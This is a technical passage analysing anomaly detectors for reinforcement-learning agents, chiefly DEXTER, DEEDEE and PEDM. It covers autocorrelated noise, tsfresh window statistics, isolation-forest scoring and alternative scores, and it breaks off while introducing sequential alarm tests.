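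The COTD paper tested its detector on LunarLander, Ant, CartPole and Pendulum, a task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright. For each task it used 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physics. COTD's average AUROC on the altered episodes ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 and was higher than PEDM's and DEXTER's in all four tasks. DEXTER did better than COTD in three of the four tasks on disturbed actions alone.

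The physics changes varied widely in severity. In CartPole, for instance, gravity could take any value from 0.1 to 50, compared with 10 in training. The averages therefore mix changes that transform the task with others too small to matter. They also do not test the guarantee, because the AUROC does not depend on $\delta$.

Aljaafari and colleagues object that such detectors need generative models that take a lot of compute, and that they depend on how well those models reconstruct transitions. The COTD paper mentions a variant that reconstructs the state two steps ahead, which it found more accurate but slower to raise an alarm.

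### Why autocorrelated noise can leave the errors unchanged

Nasvytis and colleagues predicted that one-step detectors would struggle with autocorrelated noise. Their simplest test, in which the agent observes only a single number $Y_t$ that is pure noise, shows why. In normal runs the noise is independent from step to step, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. When the shift begins, the noise becomes autocorrelated.

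A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average next value given the current one. Independent noise gives it nothing to work with:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}] = 0$$

The model therefore always predicts 0, and its squared error is $Y_{t+1}^2$. PEDM draws samples instead of making one prediction, but once its networks have learned the normal noise, the samples come from the same distribution whatever the current value is. In both cases, the distribution of the score depends only on the marginal distribution of $Y_{t+1}$.

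After onset, $Y_{t+1}$ depends on $Y_t$, but the model still makes the same prediction. If each value on its own has the same distribution as before, the score does too, so the AUROC must be 0.5. Nasvytis and colleagues measured 0.51 for noise correlated with the previous step and 0.50 for noise correlated with two steps earlier.

The result depends on shrinking the fresh random draws at onset to keep the variance equal. Otherwise, the variance grows to

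$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

For $\phi = 0.95$, this is about 10.3 times the original variance, so the standard deviation is 3.2 times as large. When a detector scores Gaussian noise by its squared error, the AUROC is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old. A ratio of 3.2 gives an AUROC of 0.81, so PEDM should have detected the change easily.

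Nasvytis and colleagues state that the noise magnitude stays constant at onset, but they do not explain how they scaled the noise. If the test used $\phi = 0.95$, as their illustration does, the measured AUROC values near 0.5 are strong indirect evidence that they rescaled it, since the AUROC should have been much higher without rescaling.

Giving the model memory would not solve the problem. If the normal noise is independent from one step to the next, a recurrent network like RIQN should learn that earlier values don't help predict the next one, and so it should also predict the mean. Predicting two steps ahead fails for the same reason.

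The reverse change is easy to detect. Suppose the normal noise is autocorrelated with $\phi = 0.95$, and a fault makes it independent over time without changing its variance. The model has learned to predict $0.95\,Y_t$, so the variance of its error rises from $(1-\phi^2)\sigma^2$ to $(1+\phi^2)\sigma^2$, a factor of about 19.5, and the AUROC is 0.86. A prediction-error detector can therefore detect the loss of a learned pattern, even though it may miss a new pattern in a previously unpredictable signal.

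The new pattern still shows in the order of the errors, which now tend to keep the same sign for many steps. A detector could find it by averaging the signed errors over ten steps, because these averages spread almost three times as widely as before. Squaring each error before averaging discards the sign. In the extreme case where the noise stays fixed throughout a ten-step window, the average squared error is lower than that of a normal window about two-thirds of the time. When Nasvytis and colleagues added up PEDM's scores over time, the detection time in this test was still 200 steps, the value they record for a miss, even though large squared errors come in clusters that might push a running total above its normal range.

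In a control task, the observation also contains the real state, so the previous reading does help to predict the next one. As a rough model, suppose the state changes slowly and the network predicts $g$ times the last reading, with $g$ between 0 and 1. The noise then contributes

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + g^2 - 2g\rho)$$

to the variance of the prediction error, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring noise values. The pure-noise test corresponds to $g = 0$, where $\rho$ has no effect. With a larger $g$, correlation between neighbouring values changes the error, but noise correlated only at every second step still has $\rho = 0$ and changes nothing.

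This fits the main exception in the results. When Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the observations of Reacher, the simulated robot arm, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.87 for noise correlated with the previous step, but only 0.50 or 0.51 for noise correlated with the step before that. However, the rough model predicts smaller errors for the first kind of noise. The errors probably grew, because PEDM's alarm responds only to unusually high scores and it went off after about 20 steps. The formula explains why PEDM missed the second kind of noise, but it is unclear why PEDM caught the first.

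## Describing a window of observations with many statistics

With autocorrelated noise, every one-step prediction error can look normal, even though the readings tend to stay too high or too low together over ten steps. DEXTER, the detector by Nasvytis and colleagues, can pick this up because it describes a whole window of recent observations instead of a single transition.

For each dimension of the observation, DEXTER takes the last ten readings and computes statistics on them with the tsfresh library. Aljaafari and colleagues report 794 statistics per dimension, so CartPole's four dimensions give 3,176 at every step. Each dimension has its own isolation forest, a model that learns from windows of normal runs and turns the statistics into a score. DEXTER averages these scores, then moves the window forward by one step.

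### What the statistics measure

Suppose a pole sways slowly, and over ten steps its angle in tenths of a degree is 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, −1, −3, −4, −3, −1. A rattling pole could produce the same ten readings in a different order: 1, −3, 4, −1, 3, −4, 1, −3, 3, −1. Some statistics are the same for both windows, and others are very different:

| Statistic | Slow sway | Rattle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
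| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Highest reading | 4 | 4 |
| Number of peaks | 1 | 4 |
| Crossings of zero | 1 | 9 |
| Autocorrelation between neighbouring readings | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| Fourier coefficient for one cycle per window (size) | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Fourier coefficient for five cycles per window (size) | 0 | 24 |

The first three rows measure level and spread. A constant offset in a sensor shifts the mean, the median and the extremes by the same amount but does not change the standard deviation. If a sensor multiplies its readings by three, the standard deviation triples, and if it sticks at one value, the standard deviation drops to zero. Changes in the physics can also affect these statistics, for example when a steady wind makes the cart settle to one side.

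Counts and peaks depend on the order of the readings. Brief spikes from a loose wire create extra peaks. A gear with too much slack may let a robot arm rock back and forth around its target, which adds crossings. This family also includes the longest run of readings above the mean and checks for repeated values. Exact repeats are rare in a continuous signal but common when a sensor sticks or hits its maximum.

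Autocorrelation compares each reading with the one $l$ steps later. The documentation of tsfresh defines it as

$$R(l) = \frac{1}{(n-l)\,\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n-l}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t+l}-\bar x)$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, $\bar x$ their mean and $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance. A smudge on a lens raises $R(1)$. Noise that is correlated only at every second step raises $R(2)$.

The Fourier spectrum measures how strongly the observations in the window vary at each frequency. A bent axle that shakes a robot at a fixed rate adds strength at one frequency. A longer pole sways more slowly, so it shifts strength towards the low frequencies.

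Entropy statistics measure irregularity. Approximate entropy, for example, is low when similar short runs of readings usually continue in similar ways. Random sensor noise should therefore raise it, and a motor stuck in a repeating cycle should lower it.

### How many of the 794 work on ten readings

Most of these statistics were not made for such short windows. Neither DEXTER's paper nor DEEDEE's counts how many still carry information, but the default settings in an early version of tsfresh make a count possible. They add up to exactly 794 if one leaves out five trend statistics that need timestamps. At least 486 of them are either undefined on ten readings or always have the same value:

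| Statistic | Unusable on ten readings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier coefficients | 376 of 400 | The settings list coefficients 0 to 99, but ten readings have only 0 to 5 |
| Changes within a band of values | 40 of 100 | The band's lower edge is at or above its upper edge |
| Trend across blocks of readings | 32 of 48 | Blocks of 10 or 50 leave a single block, and a line needs two |
| Wavelet coefficients (fit of a bump at each position) | 20 of 60 | Positions 10 to 14 lie beyond the end of the window |
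| Whether the standard deviation exceeds a share of the range | 10 of 19 | It can never exceed half the range |
| Share of readings far from the mean | 5 of 10 | None of ten readings can be more than 3 standard deviations away |
| Number of peaks | 3 of 5 | A peak that exceeds five neighbours on each side needs 11 readings |

A few other statistics never change either, such as the length of the window and the autocorrelation of each reading with itself. Another is always zero because a missing minus sign makes it count readings that are both above a trillion and below zero, an error that the current version of tsfresh has corrected. In total, about 500 of the 794 statistics are useless here, leaving about 300.

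The exact feature counts depend on the version of tsfresh. A later release drops the 40 impossible bands, and the current one adds several new entropy measures. But all three versions include the 400 Fourier features, so the feature set is broadly similar whichever one Nasvytis and colleagues used.

The remaining 300 also overlap heavily. The mean, the sum and the first Fourier coefficient differ only by constant factors. All ten readings can be reconstructed from the Fourier coefficients, so the other statistics add no information. They can still help by expressing a pattern as a single number, because an isolation forest splits on one feature at a time. The difference between a sway and a rattle, for example, is much easier to find in $R(1)$ than in ten separate readings.

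Other statistics can be computed but are unreliable. According to the tsfresh documentation, approximate entropy depends heavily on its settings in short series and should become stable only above 2,000 readings. Even $R(1)$ is noisy. When computed from ten readings of independent noise, it has an average of −0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. For noise with $\phi = 0.95$, the average is only about 0.5, because subtracting the window's own mean removes much of the slow drift.

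### Is a broad set worth having?

When labelled examples are available, keeping every statistic can work very well. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of methods for classifying time series, reports that the most effective pipeline of this type used all the tsfresh features. *Feature engineering workflow for activity recognition from synchronized inertial measurement units* (2019) argues instead that one must select features after brute-force extraction to prevent overfitting.

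In both cases, the classifier or the selection step uses labels to determine which features matter. An anomaly-agnostic detector has no such labels. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) kept the full set of features because the library's selection method needs labels.

Features that never vary in normal runs can still reveal a fault. For example, the check for repeated values may always return "no" in normal runs and "yes" as soon as a sensor sticks. It is therefore safer to discard only the features that would have the same value for any ten readings.

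### DEEDEE keeps two features

DEEDEE, the detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, uses the same windows and the same kind of scoring as DEXTER but replaces the 794 statistics with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second is the similarity between the last reading and the earlier ones, which DEEDEE measures with a Gaussian kernel, also called an RBF kernel. For a window $x_1, \dots, x_w$ in one dimension,

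$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2$$

If all earlier readings equal the last one, then $d = 0$ and $k$ has its highest value, $s$. The further they are from the last one, the closer $k$ gets to zero. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5, but its value should make no difference, because an isolation forest cuts each feature at a random point within its range, so rescaling the feature rescales the cuts too.

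The width $\sigma$ does matter, and Aljaafari and colleagues tuned it on 100 episodes. They do not say whether those episodes contained anomalies. If the episodes did, and the tuning selected the $\sigma$ that detected those anomalies best, then DEEDEE is not fully anomaly-agnostic, because known anomalies influenced its settings.

The experiments in the DEEDEE paper probably used the formula above, because the method section and the pseudocode both use the window mean and compare readings within the window. The abstract instead describes an "episode-wise mean" and a similarity "to a training summary". A mean over the whole episode would respond more slowly as the episode went on, and a comparison with training data would measure something different.

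A little algebra shows what the second feature measures. If $\bar x$ is the window's mean and $v$ its variance, then

$$d = w\left[v + (x_w - \bar x)^2\right]$$

$d$ combines the spread of the window with the distance of the last reading from the mean, so DEEDEE describes the level and spread of recent readings. Doubling every reading makes $d$ four times as large, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe it as a measure of shape that is unaffected by rescaling. In the earlier example, the slow sway and the rattle get identical features because both windows have a mean of 0, end on −1 and have $d = 82$.

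### Why features that ignore order catch autocorrelation

DEEDEE still detects autocorrelated noise well, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave the reason open. The calculation below, which is in neither paper, suggests an answer.

Take noise with variance 1 throughout, so that only its correlation changes at onset. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between two values $k$ steps apart. The variance of the mean of ten values is

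$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{100}\left[10 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{9}(10-k)\,\rho_k\right]$$

For independent noise, every $\rho_k$ is zero and the variance of the mean is 0.10. If the noise depends on the previous step with $\phi = 0.95$, then $\rho_k = 0.95^k$, the sum is 37.52, and the variance of the mean is $(10 + 75.04)/100$, or about 0.85. If the noise depends only on the value two steps back, then $\rho_k$ is $0.95^{k/2}$ for even $k$ and zero for odd $k$. The sum is 18.07 and the variance of the mean is about 0.46.

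The expected squared difference between two values $k$ steps apart is $2(1-\rho_k)$. Adding this up over the nine earlier readings gives

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = 18 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{9}\rho_k$$

The sum of the correlations is 0 for independent noise, 7.03 for noise correlated with the previous step and 3.52 for noise correlated at every second step. The table shows the results, together with the average variance inside a window:

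| | Independent noise | Correlated with the previous step | Correlated at every second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the window mean | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Average variance within a window | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Expected $d$ | 18 | 3.95 | 10.95 |

The first two rows always add up to 1, the total variance. Autocorrelation keeps readings close to their neighbours, so variance within windows falls and variance between windows rises by the same amount.

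DEEDEE can detect this even though it ignores almost all order within a window, because each window consists of consecutive readings. Shuffling the whole episode before cutting it into windows would return both features to their normal distributions.

For Gaussian noise, we can also calculate how well the mean alone would detect the correlation. A score that grows with the mean's distance from zero has an AUROC of 0.79 for noise correlated with the previous step and 0.72 for noise correlated at every second step. The usefulness of the second feature, $d$, varies more between the two kinds of noise. Only about 3% of windows of independent noise have a $d$ as low as 3.95, so that value stands out. But about 37% have a $d$ below 10.95, so the mean probably accounts for most of the detection of noise correlated at every second step.

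This explains detection only when the readings are pure noise. In a control task, they also contain the agent's own movement, which may be much larger than the noise, and the agent reacts to the errors.

### Choosing the window length

Nasvytis and colleagues chose windows of ten steps as a compromise between having enough readings to compute meaningful features and raising the alarm quickly. By the same calculation, the variance of the mean over 50 steps would rise from 0.02 to 0.50 when the noise becomes correlated with the previous step. The mean alone would have an AUROC of 0.87 with 50 steps, instead of 0.79 with ten.

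A 50-step window mixes normal and anomalous readings until the fiftieth step of an anomaly. Nasvytis and colleagues expected DEXTER to perform worse than PEDM on severe anomalies because DEXTER needs a larger window to compute its features. They suggest replacing the fixed window with several windows of different lengths.

### What each feature contributes, and what it costs to compute

Aljaafari and colleagues also tested DEEDEE with only one feature at a time. Averaging their results within each group of tests gives these AUROCs:

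| Type of anomaly | Both features | Mean only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelated noise in the observations (12 tests) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Autocorrelated noise in the state (12 tests) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Altered actions and physics (20 tests) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Both features help, and the mean is more dependable. The results only partly match the pure-noise calculation. When Aljaafari and colleagues added light noise to CartPole's state, the similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.65 for noise correlated with the previous step and 0.50 for noise correlated at every second step, as expected. When they added light noise to the observations instead, the order reversed, with 0.70 for the first kind and 0.84 for the second.

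On Reacher, the simulated robot arm, the mean alone had the same AUROC, 0.68, in six tests of altered actions and physics. These tests used minor and severe versions of three faults: a constant added to the actions, a change in body mass and an external force. The similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.51 in all six. The identical scores are strange because, if they depended mainly on the fault, a severe version should be easier to detect than a minor one.

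One possible explanation is that Aljaafari and colleagues took their normal steps from before onset in the same episode, while Mittag and colleagues took theirs from fault-free runs. Because the arm moves to its target and then stops, a detector could get an AUROC of 0.68 partly by separating early steps from late ones.

The saving in computation is much clearer. Aljaafari and colleagues trained each detector on 45 episodes of 100 steps in Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, PEDM in 4 minutes and DEXTER in 20 minutes. The abstract gives a roughly 600-fold reduction in compute, which presumably refers to the difference from DEXTER, about 550-fold.

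These are training times, which matter less than the time per step once the agent is running. The 45 episodes contain 450 non-overlapping windows, or 4,095 if the windows overlap as much as possible. If nearly all of the 20 minutes went into computing features, DEXTER took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds per window. Even 0.3 seconds would be too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second, although the overhead may differ when windows are processed one at a time.

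A designer can save time without going down to two features, for example by choosing a faster library. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) found that the computation times of six feature libraries varied by several orders of magnitude. The tsfresh library also has a setting that leaves out the statistics that take longest to compute.

### Shifts that neither detector can see

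Some shifts are too slow to notice within a single ten-step window. Suppose a sensor drifts by 0.1% of its normal range per step. Within a window, the drift changes the readings by less than 1% of that range, which is easily hidden by changes from the agent's own movement. The window mean will eventually leave its normal range, but that could take hundreds of steps. A slow oscillation that stays within the normal range might never stand out.

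Like DEXTER, DEEDEE misses changes in how the dimensions relate to each other. Each of its two features takes a single time series as input, as do the statistics in the original tsfresh paper, *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications* (2016). Suppose CartPole's angle sensor starts to report each angle three steps late, but the policy still keeps the pole moving as before. The angle readings form the same windows three steps later, and the angular velocity readings are unaffected. The fault is visible only when the two are compared, because the reported angle now keeps increasing for three steps after the velocity turns negative.

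The third gap is that neither detector uses the action, so neither could detect the swapped motor wires in the earlier example of a cart that moves at random. A more common case is an arm whose motor loses half its strength while the policy compensates by sending commands twice as large. The arm then moves as before, and only the commands change.

Adding the commands as another dimension would reveal this fault, since their level and spread would double. Detecting the swapped wires would still require a feature that combines the command with the response, as PEDM's prediction does.

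### Does DEEDEE's success count against diversity?

DEEDEE's AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in most of the tests with autocorrelated noise. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect an agent's behaviour in similar ways, so a few simple statistics are enough. This is reasonable for the anomalies in these tests, because the autocorrelated noise changes the level and spread of short windows, and the altered actions and physics can easily do so too.

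But DEXTER's features already include the mean and the variance, so lacking them cannot explain its worse results. More likely, the hundreds of other features interfere with detection, since many of them are empty or unreliable when computed from ten readings. This is evidence against using this particular collection with windows this short, and much weaker evidence against using diverse features in general.

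The tests also provide little evidence about anomalies that don't change level or spread. Suppose a robot's speed sensor, which had independent errors, fails, and the software starts to calculate speed by subtracting each position reading from the next. Suppose also that the new speed errors are as large as the old ones. If the position readings have independent errors, each error affects two neighbouring speeds in opposite directions, so neighbouring speed errors now have a correlation of −0.5.

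The variance of the window mean then falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the expected $d$ rises from 18 to 19. DEEDEE would probably miss the fault, because a mean close to the centre of its normal range does not look unusual and the change in $d$ is tiny. DEXTER has a better chance of detecting it because the average of $R(1)$ falls from −0.11 to about −0.5. But this drop is little more than one standard deviation in a single window, and the other features could easily mask it.

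Aljaafari and colleagues present their two features as carefully chosen but do not describe the alternatives they tried. If they picked the pair because it did well on these benchmarks, its success there is weaker evidence that it will detect new anomalies. They call for harder benchmarks, including anomalies deliberately built to defeat the current features.

Neither paper tests an intermediate set of a few dozen statistics that all work on ten readings, including some that depend on the order of the readings and some that span several dimensions.

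## Scoring the statistics with isolation forests fitted to normal runs

DEXTER and DEEDEE have to turn a window's statistics into one number without examples of anomalies. Both use isolation forests, a method that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. Nasvytis and colleagues say they chose it because it needs no anomalous data, its running time grows linearly with the amount of data, and it gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

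### How random cuts become a score

An isolation forest measures how quickly random cuts separate a window from the others. It consists of many trees, and each tree grows as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of normal windows.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a random value between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample. Divide the windows at that value.
3. Repeat step 2 in each part until every window is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

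By default, Weka's *IsolationForest*, an implementation in a machine-learning library, grows 100 trees from samples of 256.

Unusual windows tend to end up alone after few cuts. Suppose a sample contains five windows with means 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. A random cut between 0 and 10 has a 70% chance of separating the last window from the rest, but a 10% chance of separating the first.

To score a new window $x$, the forest passes it down every tree and counts the cuts on its path, $h(x)$. The score depends on the average count over all trees, $E[h(x)]$:

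$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the sample size and $H(i) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length in a tree whose cuts are equally likely to fall into any gap between neighbouring values. (If a tree stops early with $m$ windows still together, the path length includes an extra $c(m)$ for the missing cuts.)

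For $n = 256$, $H(255)$ is about 6.12, so $c(256)$ is $12.24 - 1.99$, or about 10.2. A window with an average path of four cuts scores $2^{-4/10.2}$, or 0.76, and one with an average path of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5. A score of 0.76 does not mean a 76% chance that something is wrong, although Nasvytis and colleagues describe the forest as predicting the probability of an anomaly.

### Training without anomalies

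Liu, Ting and Zhou state that the method also works well when the training sample contains no anomalies. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam argue in *Anomaly Detection Forest* (2020) that the method is less suited to this case, because every cut lies between values that occurred in normal data. In the example above, a new window with a mean of 1,000 follows the same path as one with a mean of 10 if their other features are equal. The score therefore stops rising once a feature leaves its normal range. This may help explain why DEEDEE's mean feature had the same AUROC for the minor and severe versions of three faults on Reacher.

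The forest can also raise false alarms. If a few of the normal windows used to fit it are unusual, new normal windows like them get short paths and therefore high scores.

An anomaly can still score higher than any normal window if it makes many features extreme at once. This is a reason to use a broad set of features, provided the anomaly affects a large share of them.

Sternby and colleagues also point out that a standard isolation forest cannot split on a feature that is constant in the normal runs, so that feature does not affect the score. For example, if the check for repeated readings never varied in normal runs, it cannot reveal a stuck sensor. Keeping such features helps only with a different scoring method.

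Sternby and colleagues' own method, the Anomaly Detection Forest, places some cuts outside the range of the sample. A new window beyond such a cut lands in an empty branch and gets a short path, which is more likely the farther the window is from the sample. The cuts typically reach up to one standard deviation beyond the normal range. A numerical feature that never varied in any normal run has a standard deviation of zero, so the forest would still not use it unless the designer set its range by hand. Sternby and colleagues report better results than with isolation forests on a collection of 14 public datasets, but they don't describe any of these as recordings of trained agents.

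### What a broad set of features costs

Each cut uses a randomly chosen feature, so the more features vary, the less often a cut uses the one that responds to a fault. About 300 of DEXTER's 794 statistics vary on ten-step windows. The other 500 are constant, so the forest ignores them and they only add computing time. If only one of the 300 responds to a fault, a path of ten cuts tests it in about 3% of trees.

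A calculation that is in none of these papers shows how this affects the score. Suppose that the features are independent and evenly spread over their normal ranges, and that a fault pushes some of them out of range and leaves the others unchanged. A cut on an unaffected feature leaves the window in a part that contains, on average, two-thirds of the remaining sample, because the window is more likely to fall in the larger part. A cut on an out-of-range feature leaves it with only half on average. For trees grown to full depth from 256 windows, this gives:

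| Share of features out of range | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.12 | 0.661 |
| Half | 7.65 | 0.596 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.59 | 0.523 |
| 1 in 100 | 10.18 | 0.502 |
| None | 10.25 | 0.500 |

With 100 trees, the random cuts alone give the average path length a standard deviation of about 0.28. A fault that affects one feature in 100 shortens the path by only 0.07, so it would be almost impossible to detect in a single window.

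This supports the suspicion that DEXTER's other statistics mask the useful ones. In this model, a fault that moves one of DEEDEE's two features scores 0.596. To get the same score from DEXTER, the fault would have to push about 150 statistics out of range. Real statistics overlap, however, so a shift in the mean moves several of them at once. The score depends on the share of features that respond, so a library with many versions of one statistic gives that statistic more weight, whether or not the designer intended it.

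The published evidence on irrelevant features is mixed. Liu and colleagues say that isolation forests work well with many irrelevant attributes. They tested this by adding random attributes to several datasets until each had 512 in total. But according to a passage quoted in the Stack Exchange question *feature selection in isolation forest how to use kurtosis*, they used only some of the 512 for each tree. They selected these before growing the tree by ranking the attributes by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

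The test therefore shows little about a forest without such a filter. The filter is also less useful for an anomaly-agnostic detector. Kurtosis can pick out relevant features when the data contain anomalies, because anomalies produce extreme values. In normal runs, it can only pick out features that are sometimes extreme in normal operation, which may not be the ones a future fault will change. The person asking the question got "awful" results with the highest-kurtosis features and good results with the lowest, though this is an anecdote about one dataset.

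Other researchers treat irrelevant features as a problem. Yang, Singh and Lee developed a method that ranks features using the training process of an isolation forest, because redundant features can make outlier detection inefficient. *PIDForest* (2019) proposes a different forest that looks for large regions containing few data points. The paper describes it as resilient to irrelevant attributes and reports that it was the best algorithm on 6 of 12 real datasets, while no other was best on more than 3. These comparisons do not show how much adding features hurts detection by an isolation forest trained only on normal runs.

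### One forest per dimension, then an average

DEXTER and DEEDEE fit a separate forest to each dimension of the observation and average the scores. The advantage of separate forests is clear when one of ten sensors fails and all its statistics leave their normal ranges. Those statistics make up only a tenth of the features in a joint forest, which gives a score of 0.523 in the model above, while the sensor's own forest gives 0.661.

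Averaging removes this advantage. If the other nine forests give 0.500, the average is 0.516, slightly lower than the joint forest's score. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may dilute information about single dimensions as the number of dimensions grows.

How much this matters depends on how widely normal scores vary. Suppose each forest's normal scores vary independently of the others, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The failed sensor's score of 0.66 is then four standard deviations above normal. The average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.04/√10, or about 0.013, so its rise of 0.016 is only 1.3 standard deviations. With 100 dimensions, the average would rise by 0.4 standard deviations.

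Taking the maximum of the ten scores avoids this dilution but has a weakness of its own. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROCs are:

| Fault | Average of ten scores | Maximum of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises by 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| All ten scores rise by 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The maximum works better for a fault confined to one dimension, and the average for a weak fault that affects all of them. In a control loop, a fault in one sensor often spreads because the policy reacts to the false readings, so averaging is less harmful than the first row suggests. But averaging is still the worse choice before the fault spreads, when there is the most time to intervene.

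The maximum also depends heavily on the dimension with the noisiest normal scores. Converting each score to its percentile among normal scores for the same dimension before taking the maximum can reduce this problem.

### Mahalanobis distance

A designer can replace the forest with another score that needs only normal data. Mittag and colleagues include three common scores in their benchmark, although all three had a lower average AUROC than their detector built on window statistics. Each score takes a vector $x$, which can be a single state, a transition or the features of a window.

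Mahalanobis distance measures how far $x$ is from the normal mean, taking into account how much the features vary and how they vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ come from normal runs. The term $\lambda I$ adds a small constant to every variance so that the matrix has a stable inverse.

Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is negligible. The score is 4.2 if both features equal 2, but 80 if one equals 2 and the other −2, because the features normally rise and fall together. Separate forests for the two features could not distinguish these cases if each feature were distributed symmetrically around 0.

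This score keeps growing with distance, unlike an isolation forest's, and it also uses features that never vary in normal runs. With $\lambda = 0.001$, if a check for repeated readings changes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1,000. But a harmless change in a very steady feature can also raise an alarm.

The method assumes that normal data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, but the angle and angular speed of a steadily swinging pendulum form a loop around zero. If the pendulum jams at the bottom, both values are zero, which is the mean of the normal data. The score is then also zero, so the jammed pendulum is rated as more normal than any working one.

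A broad set of features also makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. With 300 features, the matrix has 45,150 separate variances and covariances, but the 45 training episodes used for DEEDEE's timing test contain only 450 non-overlapping windows. The score also adds up deviations across all features, so dilution remains a problem.

### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It places a small bump, the kernel $K$, on each of the $n$ normal points and adds them up:

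$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right), \qquad z = -\log\left(\hat p(x) + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents the logarithm of zero, but it also caps the score, so all sufficiently distant anomalies get about the same score. With a suitable bandwidth, the jammed pendulum scores high because no normal points lie near the middle of the loop. If $h$ is too large, the bumps fill the middle, and if it is too small, even new normal points fall between the bumps and score high.

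Density and isolation scores can rank rare normal behaviour differently. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* (Ting, 2010) describes isolation forests as measuring mass, which is the number of points in a region regardless of the region's size. In one of the report's examples, a dense cluster of 20 points lies apart from a sparse cluster of 1,000. A density score ranks the sparse cluster as more anomalous, while a mass score ranks the dense one higher.

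The second ranking counts as correct in the report on the assumption that the data contain a few anomalies. But when a detector is trained on normal runs, the 20 points are normal too. They could be the first moments after a reset, when the agent is always in nearly the same state. An isolation forest might give these moments high anomaly scores in every episode, while a density score would show that they are common in normal runs.

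Density estimation works best with few features. If a feature follows a normal distribution, 38% of its values lie within half a standard deviation of the mean. With ten such features, all independent, only 0.007% of points are that close to the mean in every feature. A set of 10,000 normal windows would contain, on average, fewer than one neighbour that close to even the most typical window, so the estimate would depend largely on the choice of bandwidth. This problem would be far worse with 300 features.

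### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder $f$ compresses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder $g$ tries to restore it. After training on normal data, the score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction:

$$z = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

This assumes that normal inputs follow patterns that a few numbers can describe, and that anomalies break those patterns. For example, if two features are always nearly equal in normal runs, a linear autoencoder can store both as a single number, their average. It then reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), an error of 2.

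But the same autoencoder reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, even if neither feature ever exceeded 1 in training. The input still follows the learned pattern, so its score is zero. A nonlinear network may not extend the pattern this far, though Mittag and colleagues also warn that autoencoders can reconstruct some anomalies too well. This could plausibly happen with a frozen sensor when the input is a window of raw readings, because one number can describe ten identical readings.

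## From a stream of scores to an alarm

Isolation forests, Mahalanobis distance and the alternatives all produce one score per time step. The simplest alarm rule compares each score with a threshold, without using earlier scores. This works for sudden, severe faults but wastes evidence when a shift is slight and lasting.

Suppose that normal scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04. In 200-step episodes, a threshold on single scores must be about 0.656 to keep false alarms to 1% of episodes. Now suppose a worn bearing raises the average score to 0.52. Single scores exceed 0.656 only about once in 2,900 steps, so 100 steps with the worn bearing have a 3% chance of raising an alarm. But the average of 100 normal scores has a standard deviation of only 0.004, so an average of 0.52 is five standard deviations above the normal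 mean. The 100 scores together are therefore overwhelming evidence of a change, even though each one looks unremarkable by itself.

### Wald's test and Page's cumulative sum

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds up evidence as it arrives. It compares two hypotheses, that the scores come from a normal distribution $p_0$ or from an anomalous one $p_1$, by keeping a running total:

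$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{p_1(A_i)}{p_0(A_i)}$$

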